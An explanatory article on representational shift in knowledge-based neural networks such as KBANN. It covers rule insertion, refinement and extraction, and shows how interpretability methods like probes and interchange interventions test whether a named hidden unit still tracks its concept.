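# Representational shift in neural networks built from symbolic rules

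## How rules are built into a network, trained and read back out

Representational shift is a change, through training, in what a unit of a neural network stands for. It matters most in knowledge-based networks, which designers build from written if-then rules, so that hidden units are named after concepts from the start. In a network for recognising promoters (the short stretches of bacterial DNA that precede genes), one such unit is named "minus-10 region", after a region about ten letters before the point where the cell starts to copy the gene. The unit at first responds to a few spellings of the region taken from the biological literature, such as TATAAT. Training on examples then changes the network's weights. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, read rules back out of the trained network. One of the rules under the heading "Minus10"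 held whenever two of three particular letters were present and no rival letter stood in their places. Training had changed the condition under the original heading. Such a rule may describe the minus-10 region better than the one the biologists supplied, or it may describe something else that helps in recognising promoters. The name alone is not enough to tell which.

The network came from KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), a system Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed at the University of Wisconsin around 1990. An expert system, a program made of hand-written rules, is limited by the quality of those rules, and for most real tasks nobody can write a complete and correct set. A network that learns from examples alone may need a great many of them, and it is hard to work out afterwards why it gives the answers it does. *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks*, Towell's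 doctoral thesis (1991), combined the two so that each could make up for the other's weaknesses. Mooney and Shavlik (2021), in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, concede that this line of research never had the lasting impact of some other work of its time, but they see a close relation between its last step, reading rules out of a network, and the present interest in explainable AI.

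### Rules and units

A rule has one or more conditions, called antecedents, and a conclusion, called the consequent, that follows when the conditions hold. In the notation of the KBANN papers, "A :- B, C" means that A is true if B and C are both true. A set of rules about one subject is called a domain theory, and it may be incomplete or wrong. In the domain theory for promoters, the top-level rule is that a promoter needs "contact" and "conformation". Contact needs a minus-35 region and a minus-10 region. Four alternative rules define a minus-10 region, each with a pattern of DNA letters at a fixed position.

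Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, place two restrictions on the rules. The rules may not contain variables, so they cannot use phrases like "every x such that", and no conclusion may depend on itself. The rules usually include intermediate conclusions, such as "contact" and "minus-10", which are neither raw inputs nor the final answer. KBANN does not require these, but they become the named hidden units. If the rules go straight from inputs to answers, the network has no hidden units, and so no intermediate concept whose meaning could shift.

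A unit is a small calculation. It receives numbers from other units over links, multiplies each by the weight of its link, and adds up the products to get its net input. It then subtracts its bias, which works as a threshold, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(net input − bias))

If the net input is well above the bias, the activation is close to 1 and the unit counts as on. If it is well below, the activation is close to 0. If it equals the bias, the activation is 0.5.

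KBANN inserts rules into a network, refines the network by training it on classified examples to correct those rules, and then extracts rules from the trained network. Shavlik (1992) used the same three steps in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* to organise the work of several other groups, which had put fuzzy rules, equations and grammars into networks.

### Inserting the rules

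KBANN starts the translation by rewriting conclusions that have more than one rule, because feeding all their antecedents into one unit can cause errors. Suppose Y follows from either of two rules, one with antecedents 1, 2 and 3, the other with antecedents 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all seven feed one unit with equal weights, no bias works. A bias low enough for 1, 2 and 3 to turn Y on also lets 1, 3, 4 and 7 turn it on, even though those four satisfy neither rule. So KBANN adds an intermediate conclusion for each rule, Y′ and Y″, and makes Y true if either of them is. The minus-10 region has four patterns, so it takes five units, one for each pattern and one above them for the region itself.

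After the rewriting, every conclusion gets exactly one unit. Final conclusions become output units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and the facts that describe an example become input units. In the promoter network, each example is a string of 57 DNA letters. Each position has four input units, one for each possible letter, for a total of 228.

A link from a positive antecedent gets a weight of 4, and a link from a negated one gets −4. The logic doesn't require the value 4, but Towell and Shavlik found that it worked well. For a conjunction with P positive antecedents, the bias is (P − ½) × 4. When all P are true and no negated antecedent is, the net input is 4P, which is 2 above the bias. If only one of these conditions fails, because one positive antecedent is false or one negated antecedent is true, the net input is 2 below the bias. The rule for TATAAT has six positive antecedents,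 so its bias is 22. A perfect match gives a net input of 24, and a match with one wrong letter gives 20.

For a disjunction, where any one antecedent is enough, the bias is 2. One true antecedent brings in 4 and clears it.

The same scheme covers M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N listed conditions are true. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a two-of-four rule with a bias of 6. Four antecedents with weight 4 therefore express "all four" at a bias of 14, "any two" at 6 and "any one" at 2. AND and OR thus differ in the network only in the value of the bias, which training can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

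### A worked example

Towell and Shavlik use the rule A :- B, C, D, not E as an illustration. It has three positive antecedents, so the bias is (3 − ½) × 4 = 10. The links from B, C and D have weight 4, and the link from E has weight −4.

| True conditions | Net input | Net input minus bias | Activation of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| B, C, D, E | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| B, C | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
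| B, C, E | 4 | −6 | 0.002 |
| none | 0 | −10 | 0.00005 |

Only the first row satisfies the rule, and the unit is on only in that row. Unlike the truth value of a logical statement, the unit's activation also depends on how close the input comes to satisfying the rule. The rule is equally false in the last four rows, but the activation there ranges from 0.12 down to almost zero.

The gap between 0.88 and 1 grows when conclusions feed into further rules. If a second unit needs both A and another conclusion like it, it receives 0.88 from each instead of 1, and its own activation is about 0.74. The network therefore matches the rules most closely when signals stay near 0 and 1, and Towell and Shavlik's informal argument that the translation is correct assumes that they do. Shavlik mentions making the logistic curve steeper towards the end of training as one way to bring a trained network closer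 to that condition.

### Making room for corrections

A network with only these links could adjust the strength of its existing antecedents but could not learn one that an expert had left out. KBANN therefore adds units and links that the domain theory does not mention. It first numbers each unit by its level, the length of the longest path from that unit down to an input. It then adds input units for any features that an expert thinks relevant but that no rule uses and, if the user asks, spare hidden units without names. Finally, it links every unit at one level to every unit at the next, gives each new link a weight of zero, and adds a small random number to every weight and bias.

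The random numbers are too small to affect any answer before training, but they are necessary for learning. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) explain why in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. The correction to a hidden unit depends on the weights of its outgoing links. If these weights are all equal, the hidden units get identical corrections and stay equal, even when the task requires them to differ.

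The near-zero links make refinement possible. As Mooney and Shavlik describe it, training can raise the weight of such a link when this reduces error, effectively adding an antecedent that the rule lacked. It can also push an original weight towards zero, effectively deleting an antecedent. Suppose that A in the worked example has a near-zero link from a further condition F, and that training raises this link's weight to 4 and changes nothing else. When E is false, A now comes on if any three of B, C, D and F are true. When all four are true, A comes on even if E is true, so E no longer always keeps A off. Changing one weight has made the strict conjunction considerably looser, although the unit keeps the label A.

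This freedom is large, since the trained promoter network has about 3,000 links, while the domain theory it came from fits on half a page. A user can remove it for particular rules by declaring them "definitional". KBANN then connects each rule's consequent only to the antecedents in that rule and keeps those links' weights fixed. Towell and Shavlik's second DNA problem concerned the points where cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences. There, they fixed the units that only define shorthand, such as Y for "C or T", but let training change the units for actual intermediate concepts.

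### Refining the network

KBANN refines its networks by backpropagation, the standard way of training networks with hidden units. Each example sets the activations of the input units, and activation spreads from there to the output units. The procedure compares the output with the correct answer and computes an error signal for each output unit. It then works backwards through the network, computing each hidden unit's error signal as a weighted sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, multiplied by a factor that depends on the hidden unit's own activation. Each weight changes in proportion to the product of the error signal of the unit it leads into and the activation of the unit it comes from.

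The training data gives correct answers only for the network's outputs. In the promoter data, each DNA string is labeled as a promoter or not, with no label for its minus-10 region. Training therefore adjusts the minus-10 unit in whatever way improves the final answer. Towell and Shavlik list this among their system's limitations, noting that the learning step ignores the symbolic meaning of the initial network.

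Another difficulty is that a knowledge-based network starts with confident answers, even where its rules are wrong. An ordinary network does not have this problem because it starts with small random weights, which keep its outputs somewhere in the middle. The promoter rules are a bad case because, taken literally, they recognise none of the 53 promoters in the data.

The usual measure of error at the time was half the squared difference between the desired output d and the actual activation a. With a logistic unit, this measure gives an error signal of

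(d − a) × a × (1 − a)

The factor a(1 − a) is largest when a is 0.5 and approaches 0 as a approaches 0 or 1. Rumelhart and colleagues thought this was a good feature because units that are not yet clearly on or off change most and the others change little, which makes learning stable. For a network built from faulty rules, this is nearly the opposite of what one wants. Take the output unit for "promoter", a conjunction of two antecedents with a bias of 6. If both antecedents are off, its activation is about 0.0025. On a real promoter the correct output is 1, so the unit is almost completely wrong, but its error signal is only about 0.0025. A unit with an activation of 0.5 would have an error signal of 0.125, about fifty times as large.

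Towell and Shavlik therefore switched to the cross-entropy error, which Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, had recommended for output units that are firmly off when they should be on. It treats the activation as a probability and, for each output unit, measures

−[d × log₂ a + (1 − d) × log₂(1 − a)]

When the right answer is 1, the cross-entropy is −log₂ a, which grows without limit as a approaches 0. Hinton gives the example of a unit that should be at 1 and moves from 0.0001 to 0.001. The squared error barely changes, while the cross-entropy falls by more than three bits. The awkward factor also drops out of the error signal, leaving d − a, apart from a constant. For the promoter unit this is 0.9975 instead of 0.0025, about four hundred times as large. Towell and Shavlik report that switching to cross-entropy improved both training time and accuracy on new examples.

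The remedy applies only at the output. A hidden unit's error signal still contains its own factor a(1 − a), so a named unit whose activation is close to 0 on most examples may change slowly even when the network's output is badly wrong. Other hidden units, with activations nearer the middle of their range, change more easily.

### Reading rules back out

Extraction translates the trained network back into rules. For each hidden and output unit, an algorithm searches for combinations of incoming links whose weights guarantee that the net input exceeds the bias, and writes each combination as the antecedents of a rule. The search is manageable only if every unit is either fully on or fully off, so that each link contributes its full weight or nothing. Towell and Shavlik's own algorithm groups links of similar weight and produces M-of-N rules.

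Each extracted rule also needs a consequent, but the examples don't include names for hidden units. The algorithm uses the name each hidden unit received from the domain theory before training, without checking it against what the unit now responds to. Towell and Shavlik explicitly assume that training does not significantly alter the meaning of units. Shavlik had earlier written that keeping the old labels on the new rules requires ensuring that training preserves the match between symbols and units, which he described as work still to be done.

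## What it means for a hidden unit to change its meaning

The literature uses "representational shift" for two different events, and one article contains both. Towell and Shavlik list the phrase as a keyword in their 1993 article on rule extraction, and their conclusion describes the shift as moving rules into weights and back. Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, uses it the same way in writing that the quality of the refined rules justifies the "complex representational shifts" involved. Designers make this kind of shift on purpose, and it does not require any unit to stand for something new. "Change of representation" is a clearer name for it.

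The other event, a shift in a unit's meaning, is a side effect of training, not a step in the procedure. In the 1993 article's list of limitations, Towell and Shavlik warn that training can cause large "shifts in the meanings of units" and that the rules extracted from such units can be difficult to understand. They wanted the system at least to flag these rules for review, but they gave no test for deciding which rules to flag.

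### Five outcomes for a named unit

Any feature inside a network has an input side and an output side, a distinction that *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes precise. The input side is the set of values the feature takes on different inputs, and the output side is the effect of those values on the network's answer. For the minus-10 unit, the input side is which DNA strings switch it on, and the output side is how switching it on affects the answer "promoter". Different weights govern the two sides, so training can change one and leave the other alone. At least five things can happen.

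The unit may acquire a better definition of the same concept. The original patterns for the minus-10 region require every listed letter to match, yet no letter appears in every real promoter. Towell and Shavlik put the probability of each of three letters in the pattern at about 0.85. If those three varied independently, a rule that required all of them would miss almost four in ten real regions. A unit that can activate when a letter is missing is therefore a better detector of minus-10 regions, and its original name is still accurate.

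The unit may instead come to track a different concept, which is a shift in meaning in the full sense. All 53 non-promoters in the promoter data come from a single stretch of viral DNA. If this stretch happens to lack some pattern of letters unrelated to the minus-10 region, a unit that learned to detect that pattern would help separate promoters from non-promoters in this data while still carrying the label "Minus10". Towell and Shavlik don't report this happening, but a training signal based only on the final answer can't rule it out.

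A unit can also keep its meaning after the network stops using it. In the trained promoter network, "conformation", the condition about the twist of the DNA, no longer played a part in identifying promoters, and the extracted rule for promoters lists only the minus-10 and minus-35 regions. EITHER, a program that edits rules directly without using a network, also dropped the conformation rules. Towell and Shavlik concluded that the letters outside the two regions matter less than biologists had proposed. The conformation unit may still respond to exactly what its name implies, but its activity on a promoter is not part of the reason the network classifies the sequence as one.

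The concept may instead spread over several units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network that has to register whether two numbers, x₁ and x₂, are equal. One hidden unit holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Another does the same for x₂ − x₁. The numbers are equal exactly when both units are at 0. A zero in the first unit means only that x₁ is not the larger, so neither unit represents equality by itself. Shavlik thought that such distributed representations seemed undesirable in a knowledge-based network, where the extracted rules reuse the units' labels, though he allowed that there might be some way to take advantage of these representations. Conversely, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that in complex networks a single neuron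 often plays several conceptual roles.

Finally, the unit's activation may no longer stay close to 0 or 1. Suppose it is 0.6 on some inputs and 0.9 on others, and that a link of weight 10 connects the unit to a second unit with a bias of 7.5. The second unit's net input is then 6 or 9, and after subtracting the bias, its activation is 0.18 or 0.82. Rule extraction rounds both 0.6 and 0.9 up to 1, so it loses a distinction that the network's answer depends on. Intermediate values can also carry information about the answer that isn't part of the concept, which is called concept leakage.

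These outcomes can occur together. A concept that spreads over three units, for instance, will often leave each of them with in-between values.

### One set of weights, two verdicts

Comparing a trained unit with its original rule does not reveal whether training has improved the definition of the same concept or produced a different concept. A unit with two antecedents is enough to show why.

Suppose a unit encodes the rule B :- F, G with a weight of 4 on each link and a bias of 6. Training then raises the weight of F's link to 7 and changes nothing else.

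| True conditions | Activation of B before training | Activation of B after training |
|---|---|---|
| F and G | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| F only | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| G only | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| neither | 0.002 | 0.002 |

F alone now gives a net input of 7, which is 1 above the bias, so the unit turns on whether or not G is true. G alone still does not turn it on. An extraction algorithm will therefore return the rule B :- F.

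If B means "bird", F "has feathers" and G "can fly", the original rule wrongly excluded ostriches and penguins, and training has repaired it. With the same numbers but different words, B could mean "square", F "has four equal sides" and G "has four right angles". The original rule was then correct, but the trained unit activates for any rhombus, and the extracted rule, that a shape with four equal sides is a square, is false. Training could easily produce such a unit if every equal-sided shape in the training data happened to be a square, because ignoring the angles would cause no errors on that data.

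The change is a correction if F suffices for B in the world, and a shift in meaning if it does not. The starting weights, the final weights, the original rule and the extracted rule are the same in both cases, so no measure computed from these alone can distinguish learning from drift. The two cases differ only in a fact about birds and a fact about squares, so telling them apart requires independent evidence about the concept. This could be examples labelled for B itself, an expert who can judge new cases, or a laboratory measurement. Labels for the network's final answer are not enough, because training already used them and they did not prevent the drift.

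The trained unit could be read as meaning "has four equal sides", in which case it is never wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a general form of this problem. They say that part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. The last condition causes difficulty because, whenever a unit seems to make an error, somebody can write down a slightly different theory under which it makes none, and that theory will describe the network more exactly. For the unit labelled "square", B :- F is such a theory. Error is possible, they argue, only if one theory has priority over others that fit better, perhaps because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats departures from it as mistakes to correct. In a knowledge-based network, the unit's name can settle which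 theory has priority. Whoever wrote "square" in the domain theory meant squares, so a unit that comes on for a rhombus is making an error.

### Measuring the change

The distance between a unit's weights before and after training is the simplest measure of a change in meaning, but a poor one. It requires no data, and some training methods rely on it implicitly. Shavlik reports Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that the weights of a knowledge-based network should decay towards their initial values instead of zero, so that the network keeps more of the domain theory. But distance necessarily gives the bird unit and the square unit the same score, and it doesn't reliably show even whether a unit's behaviour has changed. Doubling both weights and the bias in the original B unit is a large change, but the unit still comes on in the same one case out of four, only more decisively. Raising F's weight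 from 4 to 6.1 is a much smaller change, but it alters the rule. F may also be a hidden unit itself, in which case a shift in its meaning shifts B's too, even if B's own weights stay the same.

A second candidate compares behaviour by running the unit and its original rule on the same inputs and counting how often they agree. If the rule is evaluated from the raw inputs upwards, the count also reflects changes that B inherits from F. But it treats the ostrich as a fault, even though refinement is meant to produce some disagreement. A network that agreed perfectly with the original promoter theory would recognise no promoters. The score also depends heavily on the choice of inputs. The trained B unit departs from its original rule only where F is true and G is false. If that holds for one input in a hundred, agreement is 99% for both the bird unit and the square unit.

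Fidelity is a different measure, the share of cases on which the extracted rules and the network give the same answer. It compares the network with a description made from that same network. The rule B :- F matches the unit's on-or-off behaviour perfectly in both stories, even though the rule is false in one of them.

Agreement with labelled concept data is the first measure that can distinguish the two cases. If someone labels the ostrich a bird and the rhombus not a square, the bird unit scores well and the square unit scores badly. The measure requires concept labels, which the promoter data lacks for intermediate concepts. The labelled set must also include examples that reveal the shift. If it contains no rhombus that isn't a square, the shifted unit gets a perfect score. The measure checks only how a unit responds to inputs, so a conformation unit could match its labels on every example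 even if it had no effect on the rest of the network.

Probes are a popular alternative for networks whose units have no names. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's internal activations. Because it can take a whole layer as input, it can find a concept that has spread over several units. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* by constructing a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no causal role.

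The B unit carries information that the rest of the network does not use. After training, its activation is 0.99 when F and G are both true and 0.73 when only F is, so a probe with a cut-off of 0.9 recovers the original conjunction from this unit without error. This does not show that the unit still stands for squares, because the rest of the network does not apply that cut-off. Suppose B feeds a unit for "red square", which needs both B and "red", again with weights of 4 and a bias of 6. For a red rhombus that is not a square, the net input is 4 × 0.73 + 4, or about 6.9. This exceeds the bias, so "red square" comes on even though B is less active than it would be for a square.

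### Interchange interventions

To find out what the network does with a unit, an experimenter has to change the unit and observe the effect. The standard method is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the unit's activation, then runs it on another input, the base, with the unit's activation replaced by the recorded value. If the unit represents the hypothesised concept, the output should be the one expected for the base input with the concept's value taken from the source.

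Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers, stores the sum at some location, and then adds the third. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the answer is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), the stored sum should be 9. If the experimenter copies that stored value into the base run, the answer should become 9 + 3 = 12. If the network gives the predicted answer for every pair of base and source inputs, the location holds the sum of the first two numbers and the rest of the network uses it as that sum.

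This test is part of a wider theory called causal abstraction, which treats the network and a simpler model, such as a set of rules, as causal systems and compares the effects of matching interventions on them. Perfect agreement is rare in practice, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that this measure reduces to ordinary accuracy when base and source are the same input. A network can therefore be right on every normal run and still do badly on swaps if it computes its answers differently from the simpler model.

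Passing this test is informative because a network can fail it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied it to two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained many words like "every", "some" and "no". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of new cases right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the structure of a logical model of the task. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

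For a named unit in a knowledge-based network, the rules supply the simpler model, and each swap takes only a few lines of code. For example, suppose the base input is a red shape with unequal sides and no right angles, and the source input is a rhombus without right angles. The "square" unit has an activation of 0.73 in the source run, and copying that value into the base run turns on "red square". The unit fails the test because the rhombus is not a square under the original rule, so the swap should have changed nothing.

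The bird unit fails in the same way, because its numbers are the same and the original bird rule also implies that an ostrich should leave it off. If the experimenter uses B :- F as the simpler model instead, both units pass. The result changes because *Causal Abstraction* assigns meaning to an activation by running the simpler model on the same input and reading off its value. The experimenter's choice of rules therefore determines whether 0.73 counts as "square" or "not square". An interchange intervention is much better than the original rule at examining the output side of a unit, but it doesn't by itself provide an independent way to identify the concept.

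The remedy is to take the concept's value on the source input from a label instead of a rule. The ostrich is labelled "bird", so the swap should turn the next unit on, and it does. The rhombus is labelled "not a square", so the next unit should stay off, but the swap turns it on anyway. With labelled sources, one test checks both what activates the unit and how the unit affects the rest of the network. It can therefore detect a unit that has no effect on the answer, which labels alone can't do. If the conformation unit is unused, for example, swapping its activation leaves the answer unchanged even where the theory implies a change. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) also uses the comparison as a training signal.

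### Looking for a concept that has moved

Swapping a single unit works less well once a concept has spread across several units. If two units jointly register "equal", copying one of them moves only half of the concept. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes the activations of a whole layer in new coordinates. They swap one or a few of these coordinates and translate the result back into ordinary activations. In distributed alignment search, the method used in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a computer searches for the rotation that makes the swaps succeed most often. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, both equal or both unequal. No grouping of individual units matched the obvious step-by-step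 solution, but a match appeared after a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily flexible, because any algorithm then matches any network that solves the task. Their theorem assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. These assumptions are fairly mild. If each input produces different activations in a layer, an arbitrarily complicated map can in effect identify the input and assign it whatever value the algorithm would give. If every output is reachable, the map can also translate any swap back into activations that produce the required answer.

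Their experiments show that this happens in practice. On the same task with two pairs, the match with rotations became much worse in the network's third layer, which would normally suggest that the concepts are no longer there in usable form. With a flexible non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. They then tested language models on a task in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Swaps succeeded 100% of the time in models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so any structure the test found there must have come from the map.

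Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but question what it shows. Even a contorted map, they say, is enough to control a fixed network on a fixed set of inputs, and one may as well grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But people nearly always want an explanation that also holds for inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, and a contorted map is useless for this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues had found evidence for the same point when their flexible map failed on test sentences that used different people's names from the training sentences.

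The reply is convincing, and it suggests that maps should be tested on kinds of input that weren't used to find them. But it doesn't settle how much flexibility to allow in a map. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the answer may depend on the kind of system. Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about how much complexity to allow in a probe, and never resolved it.

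Restricting the maps to simple ones is not a complete defence either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues invented a rule that no competent speaker of English follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They looked for it in a small language model, Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. The swaps had the effects that the rule implies, but the map had joined two separate directions in the model's activations, one that sorted subjects by gender and another that pushed the verb towards singular or plural.

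A more worrying case involves a concept that researchers had seriously proposed. A model adding two-digit numbers might well track whether to carry a one. The same kind of map found a "carry" feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model, and swapping it changed the tens digit as it should. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the feature's two coordinates, accuracy on addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. They note that a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model barely needed the feature to add, even though swapping it controlled the answer.

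Knowledge-based networks have an advantage over language models here, because the domain theory fixes in advance which unit should hold which concept. The map is therefore the identity, the most restrictive map that Sutter, Minder and colleagues consider. There is no search that could produce a spurious match, and because the copied value travels over the unit's own links, no map can join one unit's input side to another's output side.

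This protection lasts only while the question is about the named unit. Suppose the minus-10 unit fails its swaps, and someone suggests that the concept is still in the network, spread over a dozen neighbouring units. Checking this means searching for a map, which brings back every difficulty with flexible maps. Even a successful search might not reveal where the concept has gone. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without this establishing where in the network each concept is. The location matters to anyone who wants to keep using the label "Minus10", because finding the concept elsewhere in the layer doesn't make the label on the old unit true.

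## Why extracted rules depend on units keeping their names

Extracted rules use a hidden unit's name in at least two places. For example, "minus10" is the head of the rules that describe when the minus-10 unit activates, and it is also an antecedent in the rule for promoters. The conditions in these rules come from the trained weights, but the names come from the original domain theory. If the unit no longer tracks the minus-10 region after training, an extraction algorithm can describe the unit's behaviour perfectly and still produce rules that are biologically false.

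### SUBSET: searching for sufficient links

SUBSET searches, one hidden or output unit at a time, for sets of incoming links that are enough to raise the net input above the bias, regardless of the signals on the other links. Towell and Shavlik wrote it as a baseline, similar to earlier methods by Saito and Nakano and by Fu. Because it treats every unit as fully on or fully off, positive weights can produce only unnegated antecedents, and negative weights only negated ones.

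Take unit A from the earlier worked example, with weights of 4 from B, C and D and −4 from E, and suppose that training has lowered its bias from 10 to 6. SUBSET first collects sets of positive links whose weights add up to more than 6. One link gives 4, which is too little. Any two give 8, and all three give 12. For each of these sets, the algorithm then looks for negative links strong enough to cancel the surplus. A pair has a surplus of 2, which E can cancel, so each pair also needs "not E". All three together have a surplus of 6, and E takes away only 4. The result is four rules:

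- A :- B, C, not E
- A :- B, D, not E
- A :- C, D, not E
- A :- B, C, D

A single M-of-N rule covers all four: A holds if at least three of the conditions B, C, D and "not E" are true. Towell and Shavlik kept finding such patterns in SUBSET's output, which gave them the idea for their main algorithm.

The number of sets SUBSET has to search doubles with each extra link, so a unit with 20 links has more than a million. Every practical version therefore limits the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four antecedents per rule and still got more than 400 rules for a single output unit. Towell and Shavlik instead capped the number of sets per unit and got 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, their second DNA problem. Because of the cap, their rules miss some of the conditions that turn a unit on.

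### M-of-N: grouping the links

The M-of-N algorithm treats links of similar weight as interchangeable, so that only the number of true antecedents in a group matters. It has six steps:

1. Group the links into each unit by weight. Each link starts as its own group, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
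3. Remove groups that cannot affect whether the unit comes on, and also groups that made no difference on any training example.
4. Freeze the link weights and retrain only the biases, with a steeper logistic curve that brings activations closer to 0 and 1.
5. Write one rule per unit, with the bias as a threshold and the remaining links as weighted antecedents.
6. Where possible, rewrite the rule without weights.

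Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), illustrate the steps with a unit called Z, which has seven links and a bias of 10.9. The links from A, C and F have weights close to 6, and those from B, D, E and G have weights close to 1. Grouping and averaging turn these into three links of 6.1 and four of 1.1. The four light links add up to at most 4.4, so the possible net inputs are as follows:

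| True among A, C and F | Net input if B, D, E and G are all false | Net input if B, D, E and G are all true | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4.4 | off |
| one | 6.1 | 10.5 | off |
| two | 12.2 | 16.6 | on |
| three | 18.3 | 22.7 | on |

The light links never change the outcome, so step 3 deletes them, and the bias needs no adjustment. Step 5 gives the rule that Z holds if 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F exceeds 10.9, and step 6 shortens this to "2 of {A, C, F}". The margin is small, because with a bias of 10.4 instead of 10.9, one heavy link and all four light ones would turn Z on, and the short rule would be wrong.

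When two groups survive, one unit can need several rules. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with a threshold of 10, four antecedents of weight 5.1 and three of weight 3.5. The unit turns on if two of the heavier antecedents are true, or one heavier and two lighter, or all three lighter. If rewriting the unit without weights would take more than five rules, the algorithm keeps the weights.

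The second half of step 3 is riskier than the first because it relies on the training examples. Suppose a unit still applies the condition "not E", but E is never true in a training example that meets the unit's other conditions. Removing E's link then changes nothing on the training examples, so the algorithm drops the condition. The extracted rule is now too broad for its name, even though training never altered the unit.

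### The argument for keeping the names

Step 5 writes the name of the unit at the head of its rule. The reasoning that would justify this runs roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the unit stood for concept C.
2. Training did not significantly alter the unit's meaning.
3. Units are always nearly on or nearly off, so a logical rule can state when this one comes on.
4. Therefore the extracted rule states when C holds.

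KBANN's translation is supposed to give the units their initial meanings, and Towell and Shavlik state the other two premises as assumptions. The three premises differ greatly in how well they are supported.

Hidden units that come from the domain theory have a known starting meaning because each begins by following its rule. Other hidden units have no such meaning. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) added units to the splice-junction network, each connected to a window of 20 DNA letters and to one output. These units started with near-zero weights and represented nothing, so they had no names to keep. The researchers labelled each one by its output and its window, as in "E/I[-10..10]". This label identifies the unit's connections but not what it detects, since little more could be said before studying the rules.

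The on-or-off premise also has reasonable support. Towell and colleagues found that it almost always held for units from the domain theory. It held less often for the added units, and they sometimes had to steepen the logistic curve during training to push those units' activations towards 0 or 1. Unit Z shows why this can be necessary. With one heavy link and all four light ones active, its net input is 0.4 below the bias and its activation is 0.40, which is too high to count as "off". A curve five times as steep would bring it down to 0.12. But this premise only concerns whether a logical rule can describe the unit, not whether the unit still matches its name. A unit named "square" could always be fully on or off and still come on for every rhombus.

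The remaining premise, that training does not alter meanings, is an odd one for a system built for refinement. If a unit's meaning were its list of conditions, a network that kept its meanings would have learned nothing about its hidden concepts. The premise makes sense only if "meaning" is the concept the unit tracks, which can stay the same while the conditions improve. But then looking at the weights cannot confirm the premise, as the bird and square units showed.

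Towell and Shavlik inspected trained networks, but their published confidence in the result varied. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* they write that examination "validates both of these assumptions". *Constructive Induction*, from the same year, says only that observation "suggests" that both are valid. The 1993 article says that meanings "usually are quite stable", but cites earlier work by Richard Sutton that casts doubt on this as a general rule. It also warns of large shifts, which it connects with domain theories that lack a needed concept. None of the three papers counts the stable and unstable units or describes a test for telling them apart. The journal received the 1993 article in September 1991, so the softer wording may be due as much to a referee as to any new observation.

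Most units may well keep their original meanings, but that doesn't help much in judging a particular rule, because a rule extracted from a unit whose meaning has shifted looks like any other.

### Why training tends to change units that are already in use

Sutton's *Two Problems with Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures for Networks* (1986) gives a reason to expect representational shift. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to its effect on the error, and a hidden unit's incoming weights can have a large effect only if the rest of the network already relies on that unit. In Sutton's example, three hidden units feed an output unit over links with weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. Other things being equal, changing the incoming weights of the unit with the strongest link has a hundred times the effect of the same change at the unit with the weakest. When new examples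 require a new feature, training therefore mostly alters the features already in use, whereas Sutton thought it should mostly alter the units that the network barely uses.

In a knowledge-based network, the named units are the ones already in use. Their outgoing links start with a weight of 4, while a spare unit's might start at 0.04. The error signal also includes the factor a(1 − a), where a is the unit's activation. This factor is about 0.11 for a named unit at 0.12 and 0.25 for a spare unit at 0.5, so the same error at the output gives the named unit a signal about forty times as large. If the named unit is firmly off, at 0.0025, its signal is only about as large as the spare unit's. The named units most at risk are therefore those near their threshold on examples the network gets wrong.

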